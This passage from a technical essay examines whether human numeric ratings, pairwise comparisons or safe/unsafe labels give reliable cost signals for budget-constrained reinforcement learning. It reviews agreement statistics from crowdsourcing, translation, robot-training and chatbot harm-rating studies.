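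The method still fails if the raters' scoring changes between robots. For example, if they stop adding the 0.01 after they have scored the older robot, the new one can reach a true cost of 32. Mixing clips of both robots in the same sessions guards against this. It does not help with a capped scale, on which the new robot could cause injuries instead of scrapes and keep the same total.

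## Experiments comparing human ratings with human comparisons

Taking the budget from an older robot works only if raters judge both robots by the same standard. Several papers on safe reinforcement learning claim that people are bad at giving consistent numbers, and use safe or unsafe labels instead. Their support for this claim is weaker than it looks.

### Tracing the claim

Bennett and colleagues prefer binary feedback because it is "more natural for humans to provide", but they cite no source alongside this claim. Wachi and colleagues write in their LoBiSaRL paper that safety feedback can often only be binary, particularly when it comes from people. They also give no source for their sentence, which is similar to one in the abstract of Bennett and colleagues' paper.

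Chirra and colleagues cite the LoBiSaRL paper for the idea that people find it more intuitive to call each state safe or unsafe, but that paper's experiments involve no people. They cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) for the stronger idea that people are less consistent with numbers, and treat that paper as having settled the matter.

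Christiano and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without a hand-written reward. People watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. A neural network learned a reward from these choices, and the agent trained on that reward. The researchers say people found it much easier to give "consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores", especially with the simulated robots and with new tricks such as a backflip. They give no figures for this, and the remark seems to be based on their experience developing the method.

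The researchers tested scores against comparisons, but a program rather than people supplied both. With the simulated robots, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from the exact total reward of each clip, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. In the Atari games, where they reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of data was consistently better. The program never made a mistake, so these results measure how well a neural network learns from each kind of data, not whether people are consistent.

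The remark is also about whether to use comparisons or absolute scores, while Chirra and colleagues have to choose between labels and numbers. A safe or unsafe label is itself an absolute score with two levels, and a rater whose idea of "3 out of 5" shifts during the day may also shift the line between safe and unsafe. Even if the remark is right, it is no reason to prefer labels to numbers.

Chirra and colleagues also cite the paper by Christiano and colleagues to support having evaluators call a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. They argue that counting unsafe states or using personal judgment would produce less consistent answers, but Christiano and colleagues did not compare such rules. Chirra and colleagues generated all the feedback in their experiments with a script that read the true cost, and they recommend a test with real people.

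*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review of methods that learn from comparisons. The review covered methods published between 2012 and 2024, and researchers had tested fewer than half of them with people other than themselves.

### Seven tasks on a crowdsourcing site

Better evidence for comparisons comes from outside reinforcement learning. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid jobs, with 100 workers per task. Each worker was assigned at random either to enter numbers or to compare pairs of the same items. To make the two groups' answers comparable, the researchers converted the numbers into comparisons. For example, if a worker put one person's age at 40 and the next person's at 35, the researchers counted this as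 judging the first person older.

| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, numbers | Time, comparing | Time, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between US cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Frequencies of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
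| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Quality of advertising slogans | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Search results and slogans have no right answers, so an error in those tasks means a disagreement between workers. The times are medians for a whole task, not for a single judgment.

Comparing items produced fewer errors than scoring them in all seven tasks, although the smallest gaps could be due to chance. Differences in how workers use the scale cannot explain this, because the researchers only compared numbers from the same worker. A worker who overestimated every distance by half would still have put the distances in the right order. The extra errors must come from inconsistency within each person. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two items by first scoring each one in their heads, because direct comparisons would then be no more accurate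 than comparisons derived from scores.

But each comparison also carries less information. It has two possible answers, while a relevance score from 0 to 100 has about a hundred. Shah and colleagues analyze this trade-off for d items and n judgments, with random errors of standard deviation σ_c in each number and σ_o in each comparison. For the best possible method, judged by its worst case, the average squared error per item is

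$$\text{numbers: }\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}\qquad\qquad\text{comparisons: between }\;0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}\;\text{ and }\;\frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}$$

where κ is at most ¼ and shrinks as the possible differences between items grow relative to the noise. All the expressions fall in proportion to 1/n, so collecting more data doesn't change which kind is better. The noise decides. The two limits for comparisons are very far apart, however. By these formulas, comparisons are certain to win only if numbers are at least nine times as noisy, and numbers are certain to win only if comparisons are at least 70 times as noisy. Most real cases probably lie in between, where the theorem gives no answer.

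Shah and colleagues therefore recommend a small trial with known answers before choosing. They ran one on three of their tasks. In each of 100 repetitions, they estimated the true values from five randomly chosen workers per group. For city distances, the squared error was 0.17 with comparisons and 0.33 with numbers. For piano notes it was 0.44 and 0.51, and for spelling mistakes 0.358 and 0.350. The differences for piano notes and spelling mistakes are small compared with the variation between repetitions. Comparisons gave a better ranking in all three tasks.

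Two steps in this work limit its use for a cost budget. The theory fixes the sum of the true values at zero, because comparisons can't determine their overall level. In the check with five workers, the researchers also rescaled both the estimates and the true values to run from −1 to 1, so the measure would not penalize a group that estimated every distance at twice its true length. Doubling every cost in the same way would halve the effective budget.

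### Ratings and comparisons of translations

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, measured consistency directly. Their items were 800 machine translations of sentences from German TED talks, in 400 pairs. Sixteen students rated single translations from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"), and 14 others picked the better translation of each pair or stated no preference. All were fluent in both languages. A quarter of the items came up twice, so the researchers could also check whether raters agreed with themselves. They measured both kinds of agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect:

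| Agreement | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, standardized ratings | 0.28 | – |
| Of raters with themselves, on average | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Between the most self-consistent raters | 0.51 (8 raters) | 0.39 (5 raters) |
| Between raters, without the most disputed items | 0.32 | 0.35 |

The bottom two rows use standardized ratings. Agreement between people was poor and about equal for both kinds of feedback. People agreed with themselves somewhat more when comparing than when rating, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). There were too few raters to conclude from this that the two kinds are equally consistent. The reported figures imply a 95% interval of about −0.05 to 0.26 for the difference, so comparisons could have no advantage or a large one.

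The alphas are also not strictly comparable. Kreutzer and colleagues used an interval scale for the ratings and an ordinal scale for the comparisons, and comparing two translations is a different task from rating one. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by converting both kinds of answer to the same form.

Standardizing means subtracting each rater's average and dividing by the spread of that rater's scores. This removes differences in harshness, which is why agreement rose from 0.23 to 0.28. Standardizing would be a mistake for a cost budget, because it gives every rater an average of zero. If one person rates only clips of a careful robot and another rates only clips of a reckless one, both sets of standardized scores average zero, and the robots look equally safe.

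Afterwards, the raters said they had found it hard to rate translations when they had to weigh different types of error against each other, or when long sentences had few but serious mistakes. They found it hard to compare two translations that were similar or similarly bad. On a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy), they gave comparing an average of 5.7 and rating 4.8.

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained two neural networks to predict translation quality, one on the ratings and one on the comparisons. The first network's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.22 with an automatic quality measure, compared with 0.13 for the second. Training a translation program with the first network raised its score on BLEU, a standard measure of similarity to human translations, from 27.0 to 28.1. Using the second network raised it to 27.8. Ratings produced slightly better results, even though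 people found them harder to give.

The raters' consistency probably doesn't explain why ratings did better than comparisons. When a program supplied the feedback, ratings led by even more in the correlation test, 0.26 to 0.13. Christiano and colleagues found the opposite with their simulated robots, where error-free comparisons trained the network better than error-free scores. Which kind of feedback trains a better model seems to depend on the task and the learning method as much as on the people giving it.

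The reliability of the ratings still matters. In an earlier project, Kreutzer and other colleagues tried to learn from 148,000 star ratings that users of a shopping site had given to about 70,000 translated product titles. This failed, and the researchers blamed the users' unreliable judgments. The later study succeeded with only 800 translations, rated by people who took the task seriously.

### Speed and effort with simulated robots

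In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested ratings against comparisons in the setting that Christiano and colleagues had used. Twenty people each trained one of three simulated robots twice, once with ratings and once with comparisons, in random order for 30 minutes each time. They gave about 14 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute, so a comparison took 62% longer than a rating. For a running robot called Cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long, mainly because the two clips being compared often looked alike.

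People gave fewer answers per minute when comparing than when rating, but they watched slightly more clips, because each comparison involves two. At 8.7 comparisons a minute, they viewed about 17 clips, against 14 when rating.

Participants found comparisons more demanding and discouraging than ratings, but they liked the two methods equally well. Agents trained from ratings did as well as or better than agents trained from comparisons, but each robot had only six or seven participants, and results varied widely between participants. Ratings had the clearest lead when White and colleagues kept only the three best participants for each robot, a choice they made after seeing the results.

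The ratings in this study had only two levels, such as "good" and "bad", so they were in effect binary labels. The speed advantage may not extend to a finer scale. White and colleagues did not measure consistency, and they mention fatigue and wandering attention as problems for later work.

In one test, one of the researchers rated Cheetah clips on scales with two to eight levels, with three training runs per scale. Scales with three to seven levels produced better agents than scales with two or eight. This goes against the view that binary labels work best for people, but it comes from a single rater who knew the system well and a task without any danger.

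Kharyal and colleagues let people choose how many rating levels to use. Eight participants gave 100 ratings each to clips of one or both of two simulated robots. Some used four levels and others as many as twelve, and a few levels contained only a single clip. Participants often gave different ratings to clips with a similar true reward. Kharyal and colleagues see this as a sign that people value things the simulator's reward leaves out. It could equally be inconsistency, and the reported comparison between ratings and the simulator's reward cannot separate the two explanations. Showing some clips twice, as Kreutzer and colleagues did, would help separate them. If a person gives two clips different ratings and repeats both ratings later, the difference is probably a real preference.

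The participants found the work easy, with an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. No group made comparisons, so the study can't show whether ratings were easier than comparisons.

The training method, called R4, handles such uneven ratings by using only their order. It takes one clip from each level, ranks the clips by their predicted total reward, and adjusts the reward model until the ranking matches the ratings. Agents trained this way learned faster and earned more than agents trained with the method of White and colleagues on the same human ratings. Results with human ratings were close to those with error-free simulated ratings. This is encouraging for learning a reward from ratings, but it depends on ignoring the distance between levels. Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the ratings contain no errors, their method accepts every reward function that puts the levels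 in the right order. Doubling all rewards, or adding the same amount to every time step in clips of equal length, doesn't change that order, so the method doesn't determine the reward's scale or zero point, both of which a budget needs.

### Do people judge everything by comparing?

Psychologists have long made the case for comparisons. In 1927 Louis Thurstone proposed a law of comparative judgment. In his model, a person's impression of an item varies from one occasion to the next, and people choose the item that leaves the stronger impression. How often they choose one item over another then shows how far apart the two are. Shah and colleagues use a version of this model in their theory.

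Experiments on sound and other simple sensations support the view that absolute judgments are harder than comparisons. In a 1956 review, George Miller reported that people could reliably identify only about six different pitches when they heard one tone at a time, although they can tell far more tones apart when they hear two in a row. In *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (2005), Neil Stewart, Gordon Brown and Nick Chater explained such results by arguing that people keep no lasting scale of absolute magnitudes in memory and instead judge each item by how it differs from the one before. If that also holds for danger, a rating is a comparison with whatever the rater happened to see last, and it would be better to choose that item deliberately.

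Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons* also argues that, in practice, scores between 0 and 1 for an AI system's actions must be sensitive to slight differences in quality, because the system otherwise has no incentive to make small improvements. The scores must also be extremely consistent, which conflicts with the need for sensitivity. Suppose two clips differ in danger by 0.01, and a rater's scores for the same clip vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. The scores put the clips in the right order only 56% of the time, and each clip needs about 200 ratings before the difference between their average scores is twice its standard error. A rater who rounds to the nearest 0.5 would be more consistent but would rarely register the difference.

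Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs object to the use of this psychology in education, where some examiners now grade essays by comparing them in pairs. In *Critiquing the Rationales for Using Comparative Judgement* (2022), they argue that advocates of pairwise grading treat its psychological basis superficially and give incomplete and inconsistent reasons for using it.

The results for tones may not apply to safety judgments, because the tones in these experiments differ in one respect, such as pitch, while two clips of a delivery robot may differ in speed, in distance and in who is nearby. Suppose the robot passes an adult quickly in one clip and a small child slowly in the other. A person who sees the clips together must still decide how much speed matters relative to the child's age. Raters in the study by Kreutzer and colleagues struggled with this kind of weighing when they rated translations,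 but choosing between two translations with different faults requires it too.

The experimental results are also less uniform than the theory. Comparing clearly helped with city distances and circles, which differ in a single quantity. It helped very little with advertising slogans, which workers judged on originality, clarity and relevance together, and it did not improve agreement between people on translations. Judging danger is probably more like the last two tasks, although some parts of it, such as the distance to a person, are simple quantities.

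### Feedback on an agent that is still learning

The raters so far have judged recorded clips or other fixed items, but people can also give feedback while an agent acts. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced a framework for this, called TAMER, in 2009. As White and colleagues describe it, a person encourages or discourages the agent for specific actions in specific states. The agent learns to predict this feedback and generally picks the action with the best predicted feedback. Christiano and colleagues note that TAMER learns from ratings instead of comparisons, and that researchers had applied it to tasks an agent can learn far more quickly than the tasks in their own work.

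Learning a fixed function from such feedback assumes that people judge an action the same way regardless of the agent's other behavior. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), James MacGlashan and colleagues found that this assumption is false, because whether people praised or criticized an action depended partly on how well the agent was currently doing. A dog trainer similarly rewards a clumsy "sit" in the first week and ignores it in the fourth.

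MacGlashan and colleagues therefore interpret feedback as the advantage of an action over the agent's current average behavior. Their training method, COACH, is built on this interpretation. It suits a reward well, because the policy update needs only advantages. A cost also needs a total to compare with the budget, and there the interpretation has a serious consequence, which follows from the definition of an advantage. If people report the cost advantage f(s,a) of each action under the current policy π, then

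$$f(s,a)=Q_C^{\pi}(s,a)-V_C^{\pi}(s)\quad\Rightarrow\quad\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,f(s,a)=0\quad\text{in every state } s$$

Here Q is the expected future cost after action a, and V is the average of Q over the agent's choices. The recorded cost averages zero in every state, so its total also averages zero for every policy, no matter how dangerous the policy is.

Suppose the delivery robot can squeeze past a person, at a future cost of 4, or wait, at no cost:

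| Stage of training | How often it squeezes past | True average cost | Feedback on squeezing past | Feedback on waiting | Average feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Later | 10% | 0.4 | 3.6 | −0.4 | 0 |

The evaluator correctly rates waiting as safer than squeezing past at both stages. But the recorded cost of squeezing past rises from 2.0 to 3.6 although the act is the same, and the average cost stays at zero although the robot has become much safer. With any positive budget, the Lagrange multiplier drops to zero, and training then ignores the cost. Real people won't follow this formula exactly, but the closer they come to it, the less useful their scores are for judging whether an agent is within its budget.

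Setting negative costs to zero does not help here. The average would be 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0 early on and 0.1 × 3.6 = 0.36 later, which would understate the robot's danger by half early on but be almost exactly right later.

Collecting feedback between rounds of training, as Chirra and colleagues do, doesn't by itself solve the problem. The evaluator still sees the agent improve from round to round and may become stricter. Binary labels have the same problem, since the evaluator may judge a pass unsafe in the tenth round that seemed acceptable in the first.

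R4 is designed to allow such changes. Early in training, when almost everything the agent does is poor, it uses several levels for poor behavior, then merges them into one as better behavior appears. Kharyal and colleagues compare this to "response shift", the way people adjust their internal standards over time, and cite research on fatigue and quality of life. A changing scale can be an advantage for a reward that only has to rank behavior, but for a cost it would change the meaning of a fixed limit.

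### The untested case

None of these experiments used human ratings of danger to enforce a limit. Most did not concern danger at all, and they also removed the zero point or the unit of the scale before testing or using the feedback:

| Study | What happened to the scale |
|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | set the average of the learned rewards to zero and fixed their spread |
| Shah and colleagues | stretched estimates and true values to run from −1 to 1 |
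| Kreutzer and colleagues | standardized each rater's scores, then rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1 |
| White and colleagues | rescaled predicted totals to run from 0 to 1, relative to the other rated clips |
| Kharyal and colleagues | used only the order of the levels |

These steps are sensible when the aim is to find the better of two behaviors. But they also keep any error in the level of the scale from showing up in the results, so the successes with ratings provide little evidence about costs. The successes with comparisons also provide little evidence about costs, because comparisons contain no level.

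A direct test could use a simulator that records the true cost of every clip. One group would rate the clips with numbers, another would compare them, and a third would label them safe or unsafe. All three groups would see the same clips, with some repeated weeks later. The main measure would be the difference between a run's estimated and true total cost, since raters can agree closely and all be too lenient. The experimenter would then train agents on each kind of feedback and count how often their true cost exceeds the budget.

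Such a test needs many clips of safe behavior, because even rare false alarms use up much of a budget over a long run. Measuring a false-alarm rate of about 1% to within a quarter of a percentage point, or 2.5 units in a run of 1,000 steps, requires roughly 6,000 labels if the mistakes are independent. If people labeled as fast as White and colleagues' participants, this would take about seven hours in total, which a few dozen people could share in an afternoon.

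## How far people agree when they score the safety of AI outputs

The closest existing evidence on numeric ratings of danger comes from studies of chatbots. People read a user's message (the *prompt*) or the chatbot's reply (the *response*) and score how harmful it is. These studies don't involve training an agent under a budget, but they show how far people agree when they score harm numerically. Agreement ranges from no better than chance to nearly perfect.

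### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) chose raters who should agree more than most. Three certified psychiatrists scored 360 responses from four chatbots to invented messages about mental health, on topics from ADHD to suicidal thoughts. They gave each response eight scores from 1 to 5. Two were for harm (how severe it could be and how likely it was) and six were for quality, such as empathy and correctness. Each scale had detailed descriptions of its points, and the psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing their differences.

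The raters still agreed poorly on every factor. The intraclass correlation for a single rater, calculated so that constant gaps between raters count as disagreement, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. It was 0.19 for the severity of harm and 0.16 for its likelihood. Jafari and colleagues use the rule of thumb that anything below 0.40 is poor.

Jafari and colleagues report the widest disagreement on suicide and self-harm, although raters disagreed as much about hallucinations. The mean absolute deviation between raters was 0.60 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, 0.60 for responses about hallucinations, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02), but it is only 0.14 points.

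Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes after the scoring. The clearest evidence that the psychiatrists had not been careless concerns a factor called "boundaries", which covers how well a response makes the limits of an AI clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Another gave scores of 3, 4 and 5, and 96% of the responses this psychiatrist scored 4 got a 2 from the first. The stricter psychiatrist explained that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, which few responses did. The more lenient one was satisfied if a response did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Their scores follow from these two rules, rather than scattering as they would if the psychiatrists had been careless.

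The psychiatrists also described different priorities. One asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold response would make the person close the chat and never seek help. The third stressed culture, because a response that suits one community may be wrong for another.

This explains the boundaries scores well, but it is weaker evidence about the harm scores. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so nobody knows how consistently each would score the same response again. Jafari and colleagues also describe 5 as the best score on every factor in one passage, and as the most harmful score on the two harm factors in another. The strict psychiatrist's average harm scores of 4.73 and 4.78 could therefore mean "nearly harmless" or "very dangerous". Either way, averages so close to one end of the scale mean the scores varied little between responses,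 which lowers an intraclass correlation even if the raters are careful.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more rater training would help, because one expert would have to give up a clinical philosophy. For boundaries, it may be easier to have raters record whether a response mentions that it comes from an AI, a question all three psychiatrists could answer identically. Whoever sets the budget would then assign a cost to a missing reminder. The experts would still disagree about values, but their disagreement would no longer distort the measurements.

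### The same order at different levels

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) studied harm to disabled people. Four raters, with experience of disability spanning mobility, low vision, mental health and neurodiversity, scored 175 prompts from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The prompts covered twelve categories of harm, such as dangerous advice, stereotypes and pity. The raters' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.63. It was lower, between 0.43 and 0.56, when they used a scale of mild, moderate and severe to rate the harm's urgency, its legal consequences and how badly it hurt the person.

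The raters' scores on the five-point scale differed widely, with a median of 2 for one rater and 4 for another. But they ranked the twelve categories almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Part of this agreement comes from averaging, since each category contains at least ten prompts and random slips largely cancel out. Kim and colleagues also report that each rater's highest-rated categories matched that rater's own disability experience, but this effect must be small if the rankings were so similar.

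Raters who agree on the order of outputs can still disagree on whether an agent stays within a budget, because their totals differ. If a rating of 1 counts as no cost, 2 as one unit and so on, 25 typical outputs cost about 25 units by the lenient rater's scores and about 75 by the strict rater's. The agent would then meet a budget of 50 only by the lenient rater's scores. A threshold at 3 has the same weakness, because it allows a typical output as the lenient rater scores it and forbids one as the strict rater does.

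Fixed points on the scale might help raters agree. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) recruited 100 people in the United States through an online platform and had each person score the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They gave the raters a question about the weather in Seattle as the example of a 0 and a question about how to traffic children across borders as the example of a 100. The raters placed everything else in between according to their own values.

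A language model wrote the prompts at eleven intended levels of harm, from 0.0 to 1.0. Li and colleagues deliberately took 64% of the prompts from the three middle levels. The ratings followed the intended levels moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.59, and people disagreed most at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One disputed prompt asks which objects the academic literature mentions most often in cases of self-harm, which could come from a student writing an essay or a person in danger.

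This pattern is partly due to arithmetic. A prompt can average 2 out of 100 only if nearly everyone scores it close to zero, while an average of 50 is possible with any amount of disagreement. The study still shows that examples at the ends of the scale don't ensure agreement in the middle. Two people can accept both examples and score the same borderline prompt 30 and 70.

Li and colleagues also looked at why people disagreed. People who had seen more abuse online gave higher scores, while men and more educated or more liberal people gave lower ones. These traits on their own explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, compared with 27% for features of the prompts.

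Predicting individual scores gives better evidence that raters have stable personal standards. When the researchers showed the language model GPT-4.1 how one person had scored 100 prompts, it predicted that person's scores on the other 50 with an average error of about 20 points. With the group's average scores instead, the error was about 25 points, so something about each rater carries over from prompt to prompt. The remaining 20-point error could come from the model's mistakes or the raters' own inconsistency.

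### A study with high agreement

Other researchers have found that people can agree well on numerical scores for harm. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), Van Doren and Ford had 17 trained raters score 2,904 responses from four chatbots. The prompts were designed to provoke the chatbots into helping with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behavior. Raters used a five-point scale based on consequences, where a 2 meant a minor, negligible impact and a 5 meant severe and possibly irreversible harm. They gave 47,408 ratings in total, about 16 per response.

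Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.80, which is good by the usual benchmark. A constant gap between raters also lowers alpha, so a value this high would be unlikely if some raters had been consistently much harsher than others. These 17 people seem to have ranked the outputs similarly and, to a fair extent, given them similar scores. This is the strongest evidence here that people can supply usable numbers, although the raters could all have been too harsh or too lenient.

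A single alpha for the whole data set hides large differences, however. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, sent the same prompts to four newer chatbots, had 12 raters score the responses, and calculated agreement for each of the eight chatbots. They added Gwet's AC2, a statistic that assumes less agreement by chance when most ratings fall in one category. Five of the chatbots show the range:

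| Chatbot | Ratings of "not at all harmful" | "Mildly harmful" | "Very" or "extremely harmful" | Alpha | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 4% | 9% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Pixtral 12B | 38% | 9% | 38% | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 11% | 4% | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 89% | 5% | 3% | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 14% | 5% | 0.28 | 0.93 |

People barely agreed about GPT-5 when agreement was measured by alpha, but they agreed almost perfectly when it was measured by AC2. Ford and colleagues explain that most disagreements were only one step apart, and that the most common was between 1 and 2. AC2 treats differences that small as minor. The step from 1 to 2 may matter more for a budget, because it decides whether a response counts against it at all.

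### Safe or unsafe instead of a number

Replacing numeric scores with binary labels does not by itself bring agreement. Kim and colleagues also collected binary labels, with two of their four raters judging each of 525 chatbot responses as harmful or safe. The raters disagreed on 143 responses (27%), and Cohen's kappa averaged only 0.31. This is not directly comparable with the alpha of 0.63 for the five-point ratings, because the statistics differ and those ratings were of prompts, not responses.

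The disputes would also have a large effect on a budget. Both raters called about 67 of the responses harmful. If a response costs one unit only when both raters object, 13% of the responses incur a cost. If one objection is enough, 40% do. Kim and colleagues had a fifth person settle the disputes, which gave 24%. The share of responses that incur a cost can therefore vary threefold with the rule for combining labels, even though the responses are the same. The fifth person was an expert in provoking harmful responses but had no experience of disability, and flagged fewer subtle harms than the raters who had that experience.

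*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) reports better agreement on prompts that were hard for an automatic classifier, which had given them a 35% to 65% probability of being harmful. Raters chose between "completely safe", "uncertain safe", "uncertain harmful" and "completely harmful", and the researchers merged these labels into safe and harmful to train new classifiers. Kappa for the merged labels was 0.55 on the 225 prompts that more than one person had judged.

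When these raters disagreed on the four-point scale, they had usually picked neighboring points. Merging the four points into two removes disagreements between "completely safe" and "uncertain safe", but it turns equally small disagreements between "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" into complete ones. The kappa of 0.55 is therefore not evidence that two categories work better than four.

This four-point scale would also make a poor cost signal, because it mixes how harmful a prompt is with how sure the rater feels. A rater who is certain that a prompt is slightly harmful and one who is certain that it is catastrophic could both choose the top category.

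### Why the results differ

As Ten Hove and colleagues showed, the statistics behind these results are not on a common scale, so the last column of this table does not give a strict ranking:

| Study | What people judged | Guidance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Doren and Ford | responses to attempts to provoke harm | training, points described by consequences | alpha 0.80 |
| Kim and colleagues | prompts about disability | written rules, personal experience | alpha 0.63 |
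| Ferrao and colleagues | prompts that a classifier found hard | written rules with examples | kappa 0.55 |
| Kim and colleagues | responses about disability | written rules, personal experience | kappa 0.31 |
| Jafari and colleagues | responses about mental health | practice session, described points | intraclass correlation 0.09 to 0.30 |

Training and clear descriptions can't be the whole explanation, because the psychiatrists had both and still disagreed, though both may be necessary. None of these studies compared trained and untrained raters on the same items, so they don't show how much training adds.

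Agreement seems to depend more on what people are judging. Step-by-step help with a crime is plainly worse than a refusal, and most people will score the two far apart. Harmful advice to a depressed person is harder to recognize. Kim and colleagues found this contrast within one study, in which the same raters followed the same rules. Agreement was highest on physical harm and stereotypes, but kappa was only 0.18 for responses that ignored a relevant disability and 0.09 for pity. Disabled people themselves disagree about whether such responses are harmful.

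Items that are hard for a classifier aren't necessarily hard for people. Ferrao and colleagues' prompts often disguised a harmful request as fiction or role-play. Raters could agree on many of these once they had worked out what the user wanted.

Refusals may also affect agreement. "I can't help with that" is plainly harmless, so a chatbot that often refuses should produce a lot of raw agreement. In figures from Ford and colleagues, raters marked 63% of their ratings for GPT-4o as plain refusals, against 13% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, and GPT-4o had the highest alpha of all. These figures do not support Van Doren and Ford's earlier view that refusals caused the low alpha of Claude Sonnet 3.5.

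A more likely cause is how much the responses differ from each other. Suppose two raters score 100 responses from 1 to 5. They agree exactly on 90 of them and differ on the other ten, where one rater gives a 1 and the other a 2, with each rater being the harsher one five times. On a numeric scale, alpha then depends on what the 90 agreed responses look like:

| Responses on which the raters agree | Alpha |
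|---|---|
| 80 rated 1 and ten rated 5 | 0.97 |
| 80 rated 1 and ten rated 2 | 0.61 |
| 90 rated 1 | −0.05 |

The raters are equally consistent in all three cases. In the first, their disagreements are small compared with the gap between a few plainly harmful responses and the rest. In the last, the ratings differ only by small disagreements, and alpha falls below zero. The results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fit this pattern. Both received the same share of harmless ratings, but GPT-4o's other responses were more often clearly harmful, while Claude's were mostly mild.

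The same effect occurs in labels, where it is called the kappa paradox. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from the language model GPT-4o with labels from people. The two matched on 93% of responses for whether the response was relevant and on 94% for whether it contained a refusal. Kappa was 0.87 for refusals but only 0.63 for relevance, because nearly all responses were relevant.

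For a cost budget, the important quantity is the gap between two raters' total costs. If one rater had given the higher score in all ten disputes above, that rater's total would have been ten units higher in every row of the table, whatever alpha was. An agent that has learned to be careful produces mostly harmless outputs with a few mild lapses, so alpha will tend to be low even with good raters. A designer who reports only alpha or kappa omits the number needed to judge whether the agent is within its budget.

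### Severity levels and help from a model

Researchers can also define severity by facts that raters can check. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, built a set of 265,000 pairs of questions and answers with labels for 19 categories of harm. They sorted the harmful pairs into three levels according to the impact and the response it would require:

| Level | Impact | Who has to respond |
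|---|---|---|
| Minor | slight discomfort or a small, limited effect on society; breaks no law | the people affected |
| Moderate | noticeable damage to individuals, possibly death | government or professional agencies |
| Severe | mass casualties or other extreme damage to groups | national or international bodies |

"Would this need the police?" is easier to answer consistently than "How bad is this, from 1 to 3?" But the steps between the levels are far from equal. If a designer used the levels as costs of 1, 2 and 3, one death would count as much as two cases of slight discomfort. Foul language is listed as an example of minor harm and releasing a pandemic virus as an example of severe harm, so three people swearing at someone would count as much as a global pandemic. Ji and colleagues instead train their cost model on comparisons and safe or unsafe labels.

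Ji and colleagues also changed how people assign the labels. They had found that purely manual labels varied considerably even after annotators were trained extensively. They therefore had GPT-4, a language model, examine each pair and suggest labels with reasons, which the 28 annotators saw before deciding. Annotators, quality checkers, managers and researchers then agreed with one another 84% to 88% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with each group 82% to 86% of the time.

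These figures are not corrected for chance and don't measure independent agreement. Two people who both accept GPT-4's suggestion agree even if they would have chosen different labels on their own. GPT-4 also checked a fifth of the finished labels and sent back any batch in which fewer than 80% passed, so the process selects for agreement with the model.

A shared source of suggestions may still be useful for a budget, because it can keep the standard from shifting between annotators, so that a unit of cost means roughly the same throughout the data. But any mistake in GPT-4's standard spreads to all the annotators, and comparing them with each other will not reveal it.

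Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o score the severity of harmful requests from 0 to 10, then grouped the scores into four levels. The levels matched the majority vote of human annotators on 94% of the sample, with a kappa of 0.90. This agreement is high, but a majority vote doesn't show how much the individual annotators disagreed. When the researchers checked GPT-4o's scores for the harm in chatbot responses, they first turned the scores into rankings because they expected a bias in absolute scores. The rankings had a kappa of 0.85, so GPT-4o and people put responses in a similar order, but a model that scored every response two points too low could have achieved the same result.

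### Random error and disagreement about values

A simple model separates the reasons why two people give the same response different scores:

$$x_{ij}=m_i+h_j+v_{ij}+e_{ij}$$

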